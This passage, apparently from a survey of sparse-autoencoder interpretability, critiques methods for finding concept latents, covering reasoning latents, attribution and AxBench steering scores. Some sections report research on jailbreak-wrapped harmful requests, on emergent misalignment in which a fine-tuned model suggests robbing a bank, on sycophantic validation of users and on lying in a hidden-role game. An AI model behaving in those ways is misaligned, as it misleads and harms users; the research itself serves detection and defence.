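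Finally, the two sets usually differ in more than the concept, and latents for the other differences take up places on the shortlist. The order-form latents in the insider-trading comparison are one example. *Steering grids* found latents for styles of writing high in its rankings, including one for prose on the philosophy of mind. Selecting texts carefully doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) removed incoherent text, then compared 1,000 pieces of model reasoning that had earned a high reward in training with 1,000 that had earned a low one. As its title indicates, such sets can still differ in how complete the solutions are, and a latent that tracks completeness would separate them without tracking good reasoning.

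In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) repeated CC-Delta, a method for finding latents that help a model resist jailbreaks. It compares harmful requests on their own with the same requests inside a wrapper designed to get past the model's safeguards, and selects the latents whose activations on the request's tokens differ most. Of the 25 latents selected, 21 were active almost exclusively on the first token of the unwrapped prompt. A wrapped request doesn't start the prompt, so these latents separate the two sets by a surface cue, the request's position. That left only four places on the shortlist for latents that respond to content. A latent for harmful intent would have had trouble getting one, since the same harmful request appears in both sets.

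Steering did not reveal this problem. The model safely handled 51% of 404 wrapped requests without steering and 91% when Lin and colleagues steered with the 21 positional latents. Steering with the other four latents gave 50%, and steering with a random direction of the same length as the positional one gave 63%. The positional latents are useful as a defence, but both the ranking and the steering would have misled someone who took them for detectors of harmful intent.

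### The test of reasoning latents

Reasoning is hard to isolate with this method, because text that reasons step by step also has a recognisable style. Several groups had compared such text with other text and described the top latents as reasoning latents. Ma and colleagues asked whether these latents track reasoning or only words that often accompany it, such as "wait", "but" and "let".

They begin with an argument that sparsity itself favours the words. Suppose that the activation on a reasoning text has two parts. One is a cue that is the same every time, such as the presence of "wait", and lies along a single direction with strength $a$. The other is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, with total strength $b$ spread evenly over $k-1$ further directions. Even if the dictionary contains all $k$ directions exactly, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ subtracts $\lambda/2$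 from the size of each coefficient and sets any smaller coefficient to zero. The cue loses a little, while the other part consists of many small coefficients and loses nearly everything. The theorem says that the surviving share of the varying part is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

which falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps 80% of its strength. At most 5% of the squared strength of the varying part survives if it is spread over 100 directions, and less than 0.01% if it is spread over 400. A second theorem gives a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest values.

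The argument assumes that the varying part has no structure of its own. If reasoning falls into recurring kinds, such as checking a result or splitting a problem into cases, each kind could have a stable direction and survive as the cue does. Ma and colleagues call the model stylised and use it only to motivate their experiments. Where the model holds, the information about reasoning ends up outside the sparse code, so there is no reasoning latent for a search to miss.

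The experiments cover 22 configurations. The 14 main ones combine two sets of reasoning texts with seven choices of model and layer, from two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. Six others use three other models, and two use other ranking scores. One set of reasoning texts consists of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the other of general questions with explicit reasoning. These are the positive texts, and the negative texts come from the Pile. Ma and colleagues cut every text to 64 tokens and took each latent's maximum activation on each text. From dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, they kept the 100 with the highest Cohen's $d$. The average $d$ of these latents was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main configurations, so they did separate the positive texts from the negative ones.

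The first test was token injection. For each latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most on average in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into 500 texts from the Pile and compared the latent's activation on those texts and on 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start, and used the result from the one with the largest effect. In the main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the latents responded. Across all configurations, the range was from 43%, for two Gemma 2 models, to 96%, when they chose latents by the frequency ratio.

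These percentages include small effects. A latent counted as responding if its activation rose by a $d$ of 0.2, which means, for normally distributed values, that the activation is higher on an injected text than on an untouched one 56% of the time. Only 23% to 66% reached 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect. In the configuration where the fewest latents responded, injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning text. So a few words account for much of what many of these latents respond to, but only a small part for some.

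The second test was for latents whose activations injection had not changed. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 per configuration, giving Gemini 3 Pro each latent's top tokens and examples. Gemini guessed what the latent detects and tried to write two kinds of counterexample. A text without reasoning counted if it activated the latent to more than half of its highest value on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase of a reasoning text counted if the latent stayed below 5% of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind per round, and stopped early once it had three successful counterexamples of each kind.

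It judged none of the 248 latents from the main configurations or the 126 from the others to be a genuine reasoning latent. One latent in Gemma 3 4B was active on sentences about what someone first needs to do to reach a goal, followed by "then" and "must" or "should". This latent responded to advice for tourists on reaching a ruined temple, but not to a reworded explanation of how image captioning works. Another responded to "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text, including instructions for packing china.

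### How far the result reaches

No latent met the criteria, but Ma and colleagues examined only the 100 latents on the shortlist, which is 0.6% of a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 0.15% of one of 65,536. If latents for cue words fill the first 100 places, a latent that tracks reasoning could rank 101st or 5,000th. The experiments therefore show that the top of this search's ranking is unreliable, but they provide little evidence about the other 99% of the dictionary.

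The shortlist rules also exclude some plausible candidates. Besides ranking high, a latent must have a $d$ of at least 0.3 and an AUC of at least 0.6. By the formula above, a latent that is never active on the negative texts reaches that AUC only if it responds to at least 20% of the positive ones. (If ties count for nothing, as in the formula that Ma and colleagues print, the minimum is 60%.) A latent for proof by contradiction would probably fail, since few 64-token passages contain such a proof. For one Gemma 2 model, only 78 latents passed.

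The three ranking scores ranked mostly the same latents highest, so they probably miss the same latents. The choice of texts mattered much more. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 latents for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions had only 11 to 32 in common. This could be because the latents depend on subject or style, or because they represent different kinds of reasoning. Either way, a search with one set of texts misses most of the latents that a search with the other would shortlist. The search may also have missed some latents because the negative texts came from the Pile, which includes scientific papers that contain reasoning.

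The criteria are also much stricter than the ordinary standard for saying that a dictionary contains a concept. A latent that tracks baseball with an F1 of 0.84 makes mistakes, and a capable language model could find three of each kind. If a latent responds to nine in ten paraphrases, it would fail at least three times in 50 independent attempts 89% of the time. But the strictness of the criteria doesn't explain away the results, because Gemini rarely needed 50 attempts. In the 153 cases for which Ma and colleagues give figures, it finished within two rounds 75% of the time. With ten attempts, a latent that responds to nine in ten paraphrases would fail at least three times in only 7% of cases. Most of these latents must be much less reliable than that, at least on paraphrases written to make them fail.

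Whether the counterexamples are fair depends on what counts as reasoning. Working out what to wrap first when packing china is a simple kind of planning, so someone searching for planning might accept the latent that responds to it. But some of the paraphrases read more like summaries of a conclusion than like reasoning. Similarly, the injection test counts against a latent only when the concept is supposed to be independent of particular words. Inserting "inning" and "pitcher" into a recipe would presumably activate a baseball latent, but that wouldn't be evidence against the latent.

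Ma and colleagues accept much of this. They say their results don't rule out latents that respond to both a cue and reasoning, or reasoning spread over many latents. They recommend treating a contrastive ranking as a source of hypotheses.

### The case for reasoning latents

Much of the opposing evidence comes from steering. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a single latent of Llama 3.3 70B, only at the first step of its answer. The model then reasoned step by step and was at least as accurate as when the prompt asked for such reasoning, while writing much less. Steering sometimes worked even when the prompt discouraged reasoning. The paper interprets the latent as a trigger for a reasoning mode.

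A latent that triggers reasoning is a valuable find, but it need not detect reasoning. As Ma and colleagues point out, a latent that makes the model write "wait" can lead it to reconsider its answer, because the model has already learned how to continue after that word. Their own steering experiment does little to settle the question. They amplified three latents, each at one strength, and accuracy on two benchmarks stayed the same or fell, in one case from 38% to 14%, which could easily be the result of steering too hard. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that latents associated with reasoning can change how a model reasons, even if injection and paraphrase tests undermine the claim that they represent reasoning in the abstract.

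Gains from steering a chosen latent also need to be compared with gains from steering arbitrary ones. Lin and colleagues tested the DeepSeek-trained Llama model on a set of mathematics problems. It scored 86.5% without steering, 90.4% when they amplified one latent that earlier work had chosen for its activity on reasoning words, and 90.1% when they amplified a random fifth of the dictionary. The two interventions are very different, but a gain of about four points doesn't require selecting a reasoning latent.

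Other claims rest on reading the contexts in which a latent is active. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses such contexts to describe one of its top 20 latents as a proxy for exploratory reasoning and self-correction. Reading contexts can't show whether a latent responds to self-correction or to the words that express it. Ma and colleagues' tests were designed to distinguish the two. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) avoids the crowded shortlist by working without a contrast set, on the assumption that each basic reasoning behaviour has its own direction. If that assumption is right, the sparsity argument would no longer be convincing, but it needs the same kind of test.

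Lin and colleagues give latents a graded score, called nonlocality, which is finer than classifying them as genuine or not. For a token on which a latent is active, they calculate how sensitive the activation is to each token up to that point, and convert these sensitivities into shares that add up to 1. The latent's nonlocality is the entropy of the shares, in bits. It is zero if one token has all the influence and 5 if 32 tokens have equal influence. They then repeated the injection test on 100 latents. In pairs of one latent that injection did not affect and one that it affected strongly, the unaffected latent had the higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time, depending on the layer and dictionary.

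However, the two groups' averages were close. At the layer Ma and colleagues had studied, they were 4.68 and 4.38 bits, equivalent to about 26 and 21 tokens with equal influence. Even latents that respond strongly to injected words therefore usually depend on a good deal of context, so being "token-driven" is a matter of degree.

The most direct reply is *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), in which Wang, Yang and colleagues trained SAEs on a Qwen model's average activation over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, so that each latent describes a passage instead of a token. They looked for one latent for each of five relations, including planning, induction and backtracking (giving up one approach and trying another). They scored each latent by its activation rate on the target relation minus its highest rate on any other relation or on ordinary text. This penalises latents that respond to reasoning style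 in general, since the other relations share that style. They confirmed each choice on separate texts and fixed the threshold before testing.

They then rewrote the test passages, once to remove the cue words but keep the relation, and once to keep the cue words but remove the relation. The latent from the passage-level dictionary detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words. The latents from two token-level dictionaries detected less than 5%, although one of these dictionaries did best on the original wording. The passage-level latents mostly did not activate on passages with only the cue words.

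The result for the token-level dictionaries agrees with Ma and colleagues, but the 66% shows that the difficulty is not inherent in sparse dictionaries. Because all the dictionaries use activations from the same layer of the same model, the 66% also shows that this layer contains information about backtracking that doesn't depend on the usual words. Either the token-level dictionaries have no latent for it, or the search chose the wrong one. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because, in Wang and colleagues' check of 1,000 random latents, 17% of those in one of the token-level dictionaries tracked something that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 35% in the passage-level dictionary.

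Wang and colleagues used the rewritten passages only to test latents they had already chosen. The same passages could serve as the contrast set, with positive examples that backtrack without the cue words and negative examples that contain the cue words but don't backtrack. A latent for "wait" would then fall to the bottom of the ranking, and any token-level latent for backtracking itself would be more likely to reach the shortlist.

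## Finding latents through their effect on the model's output

Attribution ranks latents by how much each one contributed to text the model wrote. Comparing contrasting texts instead ranks latents by where they are active, so it can pick out latents that are active alongside a behaviour without contributing to it. Attribution uses neither labels nor the searcher's idea of the concept, so it can find latents that nobody would have thought to look for.

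### Estimating a latent's contribution

The searcher first chooses an output measure $m$, a number that is higher the more the model tends towards the behaviour in question. It could be the log-probability of a rude reply, or the gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. The direct way to measure latent $i$'s contribution is ablation, which means switching the latent off, running the rest of the model again and seeing how far $m$ falls:

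$$\Delta_i = m(f) - m(f \text{ with } f_i = 0).$$

Ablation needs a separate run for every latent. Attribution estimates the same quantity from the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes when $f_i$ changes slightly:

$$A_i = f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = f_i\,(g \cdot d_i).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the activation vector $x$, and the reconstruction error stays fixed. A single backward pass through the model gives $g$, and each latent's attribution then takes only a short sum to compute. If a latent has the value 3 and each extra unit adds 0.2 to the log-probability of the rude reply, its attribution is 0.6. A latent with the value zero has an attribution of zero, even if activating it would change the output a lot.

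The estimate matches ablation only if $m$ changes at a constant rate as the latent goes from its current value to zero. Suppose $m = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 1, where $f$ is the latent's value and is currently 10. Setting $f$ to zero lowers $m$ from almost 1 to 0.5, a drop of about 0.5. But the gradient at 10 is about 0.000045, and multiplying it by 10 gives an attribution of 0.00045, roughly a thousand times too small. A latent that has made an outcome nearly certain can therefore rank near the bottom by attribution.

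*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) warns of this failure and mentions integrated gradients as one remedy. That method averages the gradient over many steps between zero and the current value. In the example, it would recover the full 0.5, but it needs a backward pass for each step.

### Activation differences and the persona latents

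OpenAI first looked for the latents behind a harmful behaviour without using attribution. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow field also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

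To find the latents responsible, they used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for the middle layer of GPT-4o. They gave the model 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, both before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, first with one fixed strength. For the most promising latents, they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and they kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. Steering with these ten in the opposite direction also made the misaligned models behave better.

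The most effective latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Several of the others concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues identify each of the ten latents by its rank in how much its activation rose: 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. None of the nine latents whose activation rose most is among the final ten. A shortlist of the top 100 would have contained only four of the ten, and a shortlist of the top 20 only the toxic persona latent.

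No latent ranked between 574 and 1,000 qualified, which suggests that few strong ones were left just below the cut-off. But more than 99.9% of the dictionary was never steered, and a latent can affect a behaviour even if it becomes no more active, or less active, after fine-tuning. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the latents whose activation fell most, which come last in a ranking by increase. Several of them relate to helpful-assistant personas and have a causal link to aligned behaviour.

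### What attribution added

Dupre la Tour and Mossing turned to attribution because of two weaknesses in this approach. The latents whose activation changes most need not cause the behaviour, and the comparison requires a second, closely related model that lacks it. Attribution needs only one model that sometimes shows the behaviour. They collected pairs of completions to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without. For each latent's direction $d_i$ and each token $t$ of the prompt, they calculated

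$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation vector at the token and $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, so the formula estimates the effect of setting the direction to its usual level instead of zero. $g_t$ is the gradient of the completion's log-loss, and the formula has a minus sign because this loss falls as the completion becomes more likely. They averaged the result over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the same quantity for the completion without the behaviour, and averaged over all pairs. The subtraction largely cancels out whatever the two completions share, such as their subject.

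Since both completions follow the same prompt, the activations on its tokens are identical, and contrasting them would show no difference. The difference in attribution comes entirely from the gradients. The drawback is that a latent that becomes active only after the model starts its answer gets no score.

The formula also leaves out the encoder, using the projection of the whole activation onto the latent's direction instead of the latent's own value $f_i$. A latent whose value is zero can therefore get a high score, because its direction overlaps with those of other latents or with the reconstruction error. This may help find a latent whose value fell just short of the encoder's threshold, but it may also attribute to a latent effects that come from other latents with similar directions.

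They tried the method on two models. The first had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. The second sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of completions from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, they listed the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution and the 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one, then steered with every latent on each list. More of the latents chosen by attribution could shift the behaviour, in either direction, and their average shift was larger.

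Attribution ranked the same latent first in both cases. Steering with it also had the strongest effect of any latent on either list, reportedly increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. The tokens it promotes include "outrage", "unacceptable" and "evil", but GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most strongly as long-form political argument. A label based on those texts would not come up in a search for flattery or for agreeing with the user, and someone who came across the latent anyway would probably reject it after reading them.

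This latent is active on heated political writing, and its link with validation appears only when the model generates text. Finding it therefore does not establish that the dictionary contains the concept of undesirable validation. A monitor that flagged text whenever the latent was active would presumably flag many newspaper columns.

It is also less clear what attribution found that the activation differences had missed, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report whether the provocative latent was on both lists. They cut both lists at 100. In the persona study, the top 100 latents in the activation ranking included only four of the study's ten. That ranking was different, as it was averaged over nine fine-tuned models, but it suggests that a longer activation list could include some of what a shorter one misses, though testing it would take more steering. Neither study measured recall,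 since that would require knowing how many of the roughly two million other latents can also shift the behaviour.

### How a contributing latent can get no credit

Attribution needs an example of the behaviour it is meant to explain. If the behaviour appears in one answer in 1,000, a sample of 200 answers has an 82% chance of containing no example ($0.999^{200}$), and collecting 35 examples would take about 35,000 answers. The searcher could write an example by hand, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing think attribution works best on completions the model has produced. Attribution is meant to find the latents that led the model to produce a completion, and there are no such latents for text the model would never have written.

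Activation differences can reveal relevant latents without an example of the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues made only 5% of the fine-tuning data bad advice or insecure code, the toxic persona latent became more active even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment. They also ranked latents by their change in activation on the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, and the toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcasm were still among the top 100. However, a searcher would have to recognise these latents from the texts that activate them, because the steering step needs a known behaviour to grade. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward because they already knew the behaviour, could produce it easily and had fine-tuned the model only briefly.

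Like any search, attribution covers only the layer the dictionary was trained on, which was a middle layer in both OpenAI studies. Attribution can miss even a concept that has a latent there, because by that layer the model may already have copied the information from the token where the concept first appears to later tokens. Switching off the latent at the original token then changes little, although the same intervention a few layers earlier might have changed the whole answer.

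Some of the effect may lie outside the latents altogether. Since the activation is the sum of the latents' directions, a constant and the error $e$, the linear estimate of its effect splits in the same way:

$$g \cdot x = \sum_i f_i\,(g \cdot d_i) + g \cdot b_{dec} + g \cdot e.$$

The last term, $g \cdot e$, is the part of the estimated effect that is not attributed to any latent. If the latents together account for 0.5, the error for 1.5 and the constant for 0, the list of top latents describes only a quarter of the estimated effect. Calculating $g \cdot e$ takes almost no extra work, and when it is large, a short or empty list is weak evidence. A large value can mean that the dictionary has no latent for the concept, or that it has one but the encoder left it at zero. In the second case, the error should point partly along that latent's direction.

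Redundancy is harder to notice, because attribution and ablation can fail together. Suppose two latents each suffice to produce the behaviour, so that

$$m = \min(1,\, f_1 + f_2),$$

and both have the value 1. Then $m = 1$. If the searcher switches off the first latent, $m = \min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and the same happens with the second. Switching off both takes $m$ to 0. The gradient is no help, because $m$ is flat around $f_1 + f_2 = 2$, so both latents have an attribution of zero. A searcher who runs ablations to check the attributions will find perfect agreement that neither latent matters.

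Integrated gradients solve this only if the searcher moves both latents together. As both rise from 0 to 1, $m$ increases until each reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, so each latent gets a credit of 0.5. If the searcher moves the first latent alone while the second stays at 1, $m$ never changes and the first gets no credit. Switching off latents in pairs also works, but with 100 active latents there are 4,950 pairs to test, and 161,700 groups of three. Redundancy may be why suppressing single latents with deception labels never stopped Llama from lying in the hidden-role game, while suppressing three at once occasionally did.

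Amplification avoids the problem with less computation. On a neutral prompt, where both latents are at zero, raising either one to 1 raises $m$ from 0 to 1. Pushing a latent below zero can also work. If $f_1$ goes to −1 while $f_2$ stays at 1, $m$ falls to 0. OpenAI's negative steering subtracts a multiple of the latent's direction, which can push the latent below zero, so it can reveal some latents that ablation would miss.

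### Input latents and output latents

Arad and colleagues compute the output score by amplifying a latent on a neutral prompt. This score was high for the "hair" latent and almost zero for the "primary" one. They call latents with a high output score output latents, and those with a high input score input latents. Both scores use the same list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that the latent's direction most promotes.

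For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent and collect the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is

$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they give the model the prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the highest activation that any latent has there. They then find $\ell^*$, the token from the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next word, and calculate

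$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. When the token ranks near the top of a large vocabulary, the bracket is close to 1, so the score is roughly the probability of the list's highest-ranked token under steering. Scoring one latent takes about six seconds on one graphics processor. Scoring every latent would take about 27 hours for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 18 days for one of 262,144.

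They scored 100 random latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all. Most scored high on one measure and near zero on the other, or low on both. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In roughly the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

Arad and colleagues don't report how many latents score high on both measures, but they give five examples, with input scores from 0.78 to 0.91 and output scores from 0.13 to 0.39. Even these had somewhat unexpected effects on the model's output. Amplifying a latent whose top promoted token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses", and amplifying one for "long" made it write "term", as if the top token had just appeared in the text. Latents with input scores of at least 0.1 also tended to produce words that often occur with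 their top tokens.

Searches that start from the text will therefore often find different latents than searches that start from the output, though part of this difference comes from how the scores are defined. The provocative latent makes the model's writing more aggressive, and it may be a good detector of heated political argument. It could still score low on both measures if the words that activate it most are not among the tokens it promotes, and none of the promoted tokens is a likely continuation of "In my experience,". Wang and colleagues note that the tokens that activate their persona latents have no obvious relation to the concepts. Those latents also come from a middle layer, where both scores tended to be low in a different model. A latent with a low output score therefore probably doesn't immediately promote a particular word, but it may still be able to change the character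 of a whole answer.

The first test of the output score has a similar limitation, because it doesn't show that the tokens a latent promotes express the concept a searcher had in mind. Arad and colleagues steered with each latent on 50 short prompts and counted how many of its 20 promoted tokens appeared in the text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Keeping random subsets of the same size did not change the average significantly. Output scores are higher in late layers, but the filter also helped within those layers, so its benefit doesn't come only from selecting late layers. Still, a latent that promotes its listed tokens after one prompt can be expected to promote them after 50 others.

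### The AxBench scores before and after filtering

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, starts from named concepts. In the version that Arad and colleagues used, each concept is paired with one SAE latent from layer 20 or layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The model responds to ordinary instructions while a method steers it towards the concept. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, being fluent and following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

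SAEs did badly in the original evaluation. Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part, then repeatedly recalculated the average after removing latents whose output score was below a threshold.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original evaluation | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
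| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original evaluation | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original evaluation | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original evaluation | 1.075 | 1.072 |

ReFT-r1, introduced with AxBench, learns a direction for each concept from examples, and LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Arad and colleagues describe the change from the first row to the sixth as a nearly threefold improvement due to selecting better latents. They conclude that SAEs are comparable with methods that learn from examples of each concept.

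Much of the improvement came before any filtering, especially at layer 31. The score there rose by 0.330, and 0.247 of that gain (75%) was present in the unfiltered run. At layer 20, the share was 29%. Filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores were higher because their evaluation sampled different instructions for the model to follow, or because ratings by a language model are unstable. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while the original evaluation used a version of GPT-4o. If Claude tends to give higher ratings, that would raise every score.

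The order of averaging may matter as well. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues first average each of the three ratings over a concept's answers and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer includes the concept but is gibberish, with ratings of 2 for concept, 0 for fluency and 2 for following the instruction, while another is fluent but leaves the concept out, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. By the first method, both answers score 0, and so does the concept. By the second, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and the concept scores

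$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{2}} = 1.2.$$

The second method can never give a lower score than the first. The gap should be especially large for steering, which tends to leave out the concept when too weak and ruin the text when too strong.

Better steering strengths are another possible explanation. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an article that re-examines AxBench's conclusion about SAEs, reports that only a narrow range of strengths works well, so careful tuning could make a large difference. But Jørgensen and Hansen, who tuned the strength for each latent, also tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels and got scores largely consistent with the original ones. The judge or the averaging is therefore a more likely cause.

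These differences also affect the comparison with other methods, which Arad and colleagues did not rerun. If a change in the evaluation alone can raise the SAE score at layer 31 from 0.140 to 0.387, it might also raise ReFT-r1's score of 0.401, so it is unclear whether the filtered latents beat ReFT-r1 at that layer. Arad and colleagues say in the abstract of the published version that the filtered latents match existing supervised methods, but LoRA's original scores were already higher at both layers. Prompting scored about twice as high as the best SAE result.

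The filter also changes which concepts the average covers. Each concept has only one latent, and Arad and colleagues mention no replacement for a latent that the filter removes. Its concept simply drops out, and the concepts that remain keep the scores they had before. If $p$ is the share of concepts that survive, the unfiltered average is

$$\bar s = p\,\bar s_{\text{kept}} + (1-p)\,\bar s_{\text{dropped}}.$$

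Arad and colleagues don't report $p$, but their averages limit its value. No score can be negative, so at layer 20, $0.546\,p$ can't exceed 0.293 and $p$ is at most 54%. The strictest filter therefore removed at least 46% of the concepts at that layer and, by the same calculation, at least 18% at layer 31. The true figures are probably higher, since it's unlikely that every removed concept scored zero. In the sample from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents.

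Someone who wanted to steer towards all the concepts would have gained nothing from the filter. If 30% of the concepts at layer 20 survived, for example, the dropped ones scored about 0.18 on average without the filter. The filter leaves no latent to steer with for those concepts, so counting them as failures would give an overall score of 0.16, compared with 0.29 without the filter. The filter does predict well which latents will steer. That is useful for choosing among several candidates for one concept, but AxBench didn't test that situation.

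Even the prediction is inconsistent at layer 20, where raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the average from 0.373 to 0.338. The latents between those thresholds must have steered better on average than those above 0.01. This may be because few latents remained, since layer 20 is near the middle of the model, where high output scores are rare.

A different selection rule has the same limitation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and found that the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It then ranked latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and reported steering scores 52.5% higher than with the output score. But this rule ranks latents without reference to any concept, and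 the paper kept the best-performing subset of latents for each SAE. The gain again shows that some latents steer much better than others, but not that a concept whose first latent failed has a better one elsewhere in the dictionary.

To test whether better selection recovers missed concepts, researchers would have to keep every concept in the average. For each concept whose assigned latent has a low output score, they would search the rest of the dictionary for another latent that promotes the concept, and count the concept as a failure if they found none. The rise in the average score would then measure how many concepts the dictionary could produce but the original pairing of concepts with latents had missed. Jørgensen and Hansen's results with latents matched to human tags suggest that the pairing matters.

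## Concepts spread over several latents

A search that judges latents one at a time can fail on a concept that the dictionary covers completely. Suppose four latents each respond to a separate quarter of the texts about baseball and to nothing else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.4.$$

A searcher who requires an F1 of 0.8 rejects all four latents, although together they are active on every baseball text and no others. A latent for sport in general may even outrank them. If it is active on all the baseball texts and an equal number of texts about other sports, its F1 is 0.67. When a concept is split equally among $n$ latents, each has an F1 of $2/(n+1)$, which is 0.18 for ten latents.

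Scoring the latents as a group solves this problem. In the baseball example, F1 rises from 0.4 with one latent to 0.67 with two, 0.86 with three and 1 with all four. But the searcher has to find which latents belong in the group and decide how many to allow.

### Splitting

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied concepts divided among latents using a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a token. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma 2 2B. For each probe, they then selected the latent whose encoder weights were closest to it in direction, repeating this in every Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 or 65,000 latents. In every dictionary, the selected latents identified first letters less well than the probes did.

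One reason was splitting. In a dictionary for the model's earliest layer, two latents aligned with the probe for "L". Latent 7112 is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L".

To detect such cases, Chanin and colleagues used a k-sparse probe, a classifier that uses only $k$ latents. They trained a classifier on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trained a new classifier on those alone. If adding one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split. For "L", the second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01. For "N", the score hardly changed after the first latent. They chose 0.03 after looking at curves of F1 score against $k$ like these, and say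 that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well.

They don't consider this kind of splitting much of a problem, since both halves are easy to identify. Someone who finds the lowercase latent will naturally look for the uppercase one. But most concepts don't divide so predictably. A searcher who finds a latent for pitching can't tell from it whether the rest of baseball is spread over three other latents or thirty.

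### Absorption

In absorption, the dictionary has a latent for the general concept, but that latent is inactive on some texts where a more specific latent is active. In a dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 detects tokens that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active instead.

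Besides marking the word, latent 1085 contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally would. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "S" probe, only about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation is about five times as strong. When Chanin and colleagues switched off latent 1085, the model's preference for "S" as the first letter fell far more than when they switched off any other latent. After they removed the part of its direction that lies along the probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

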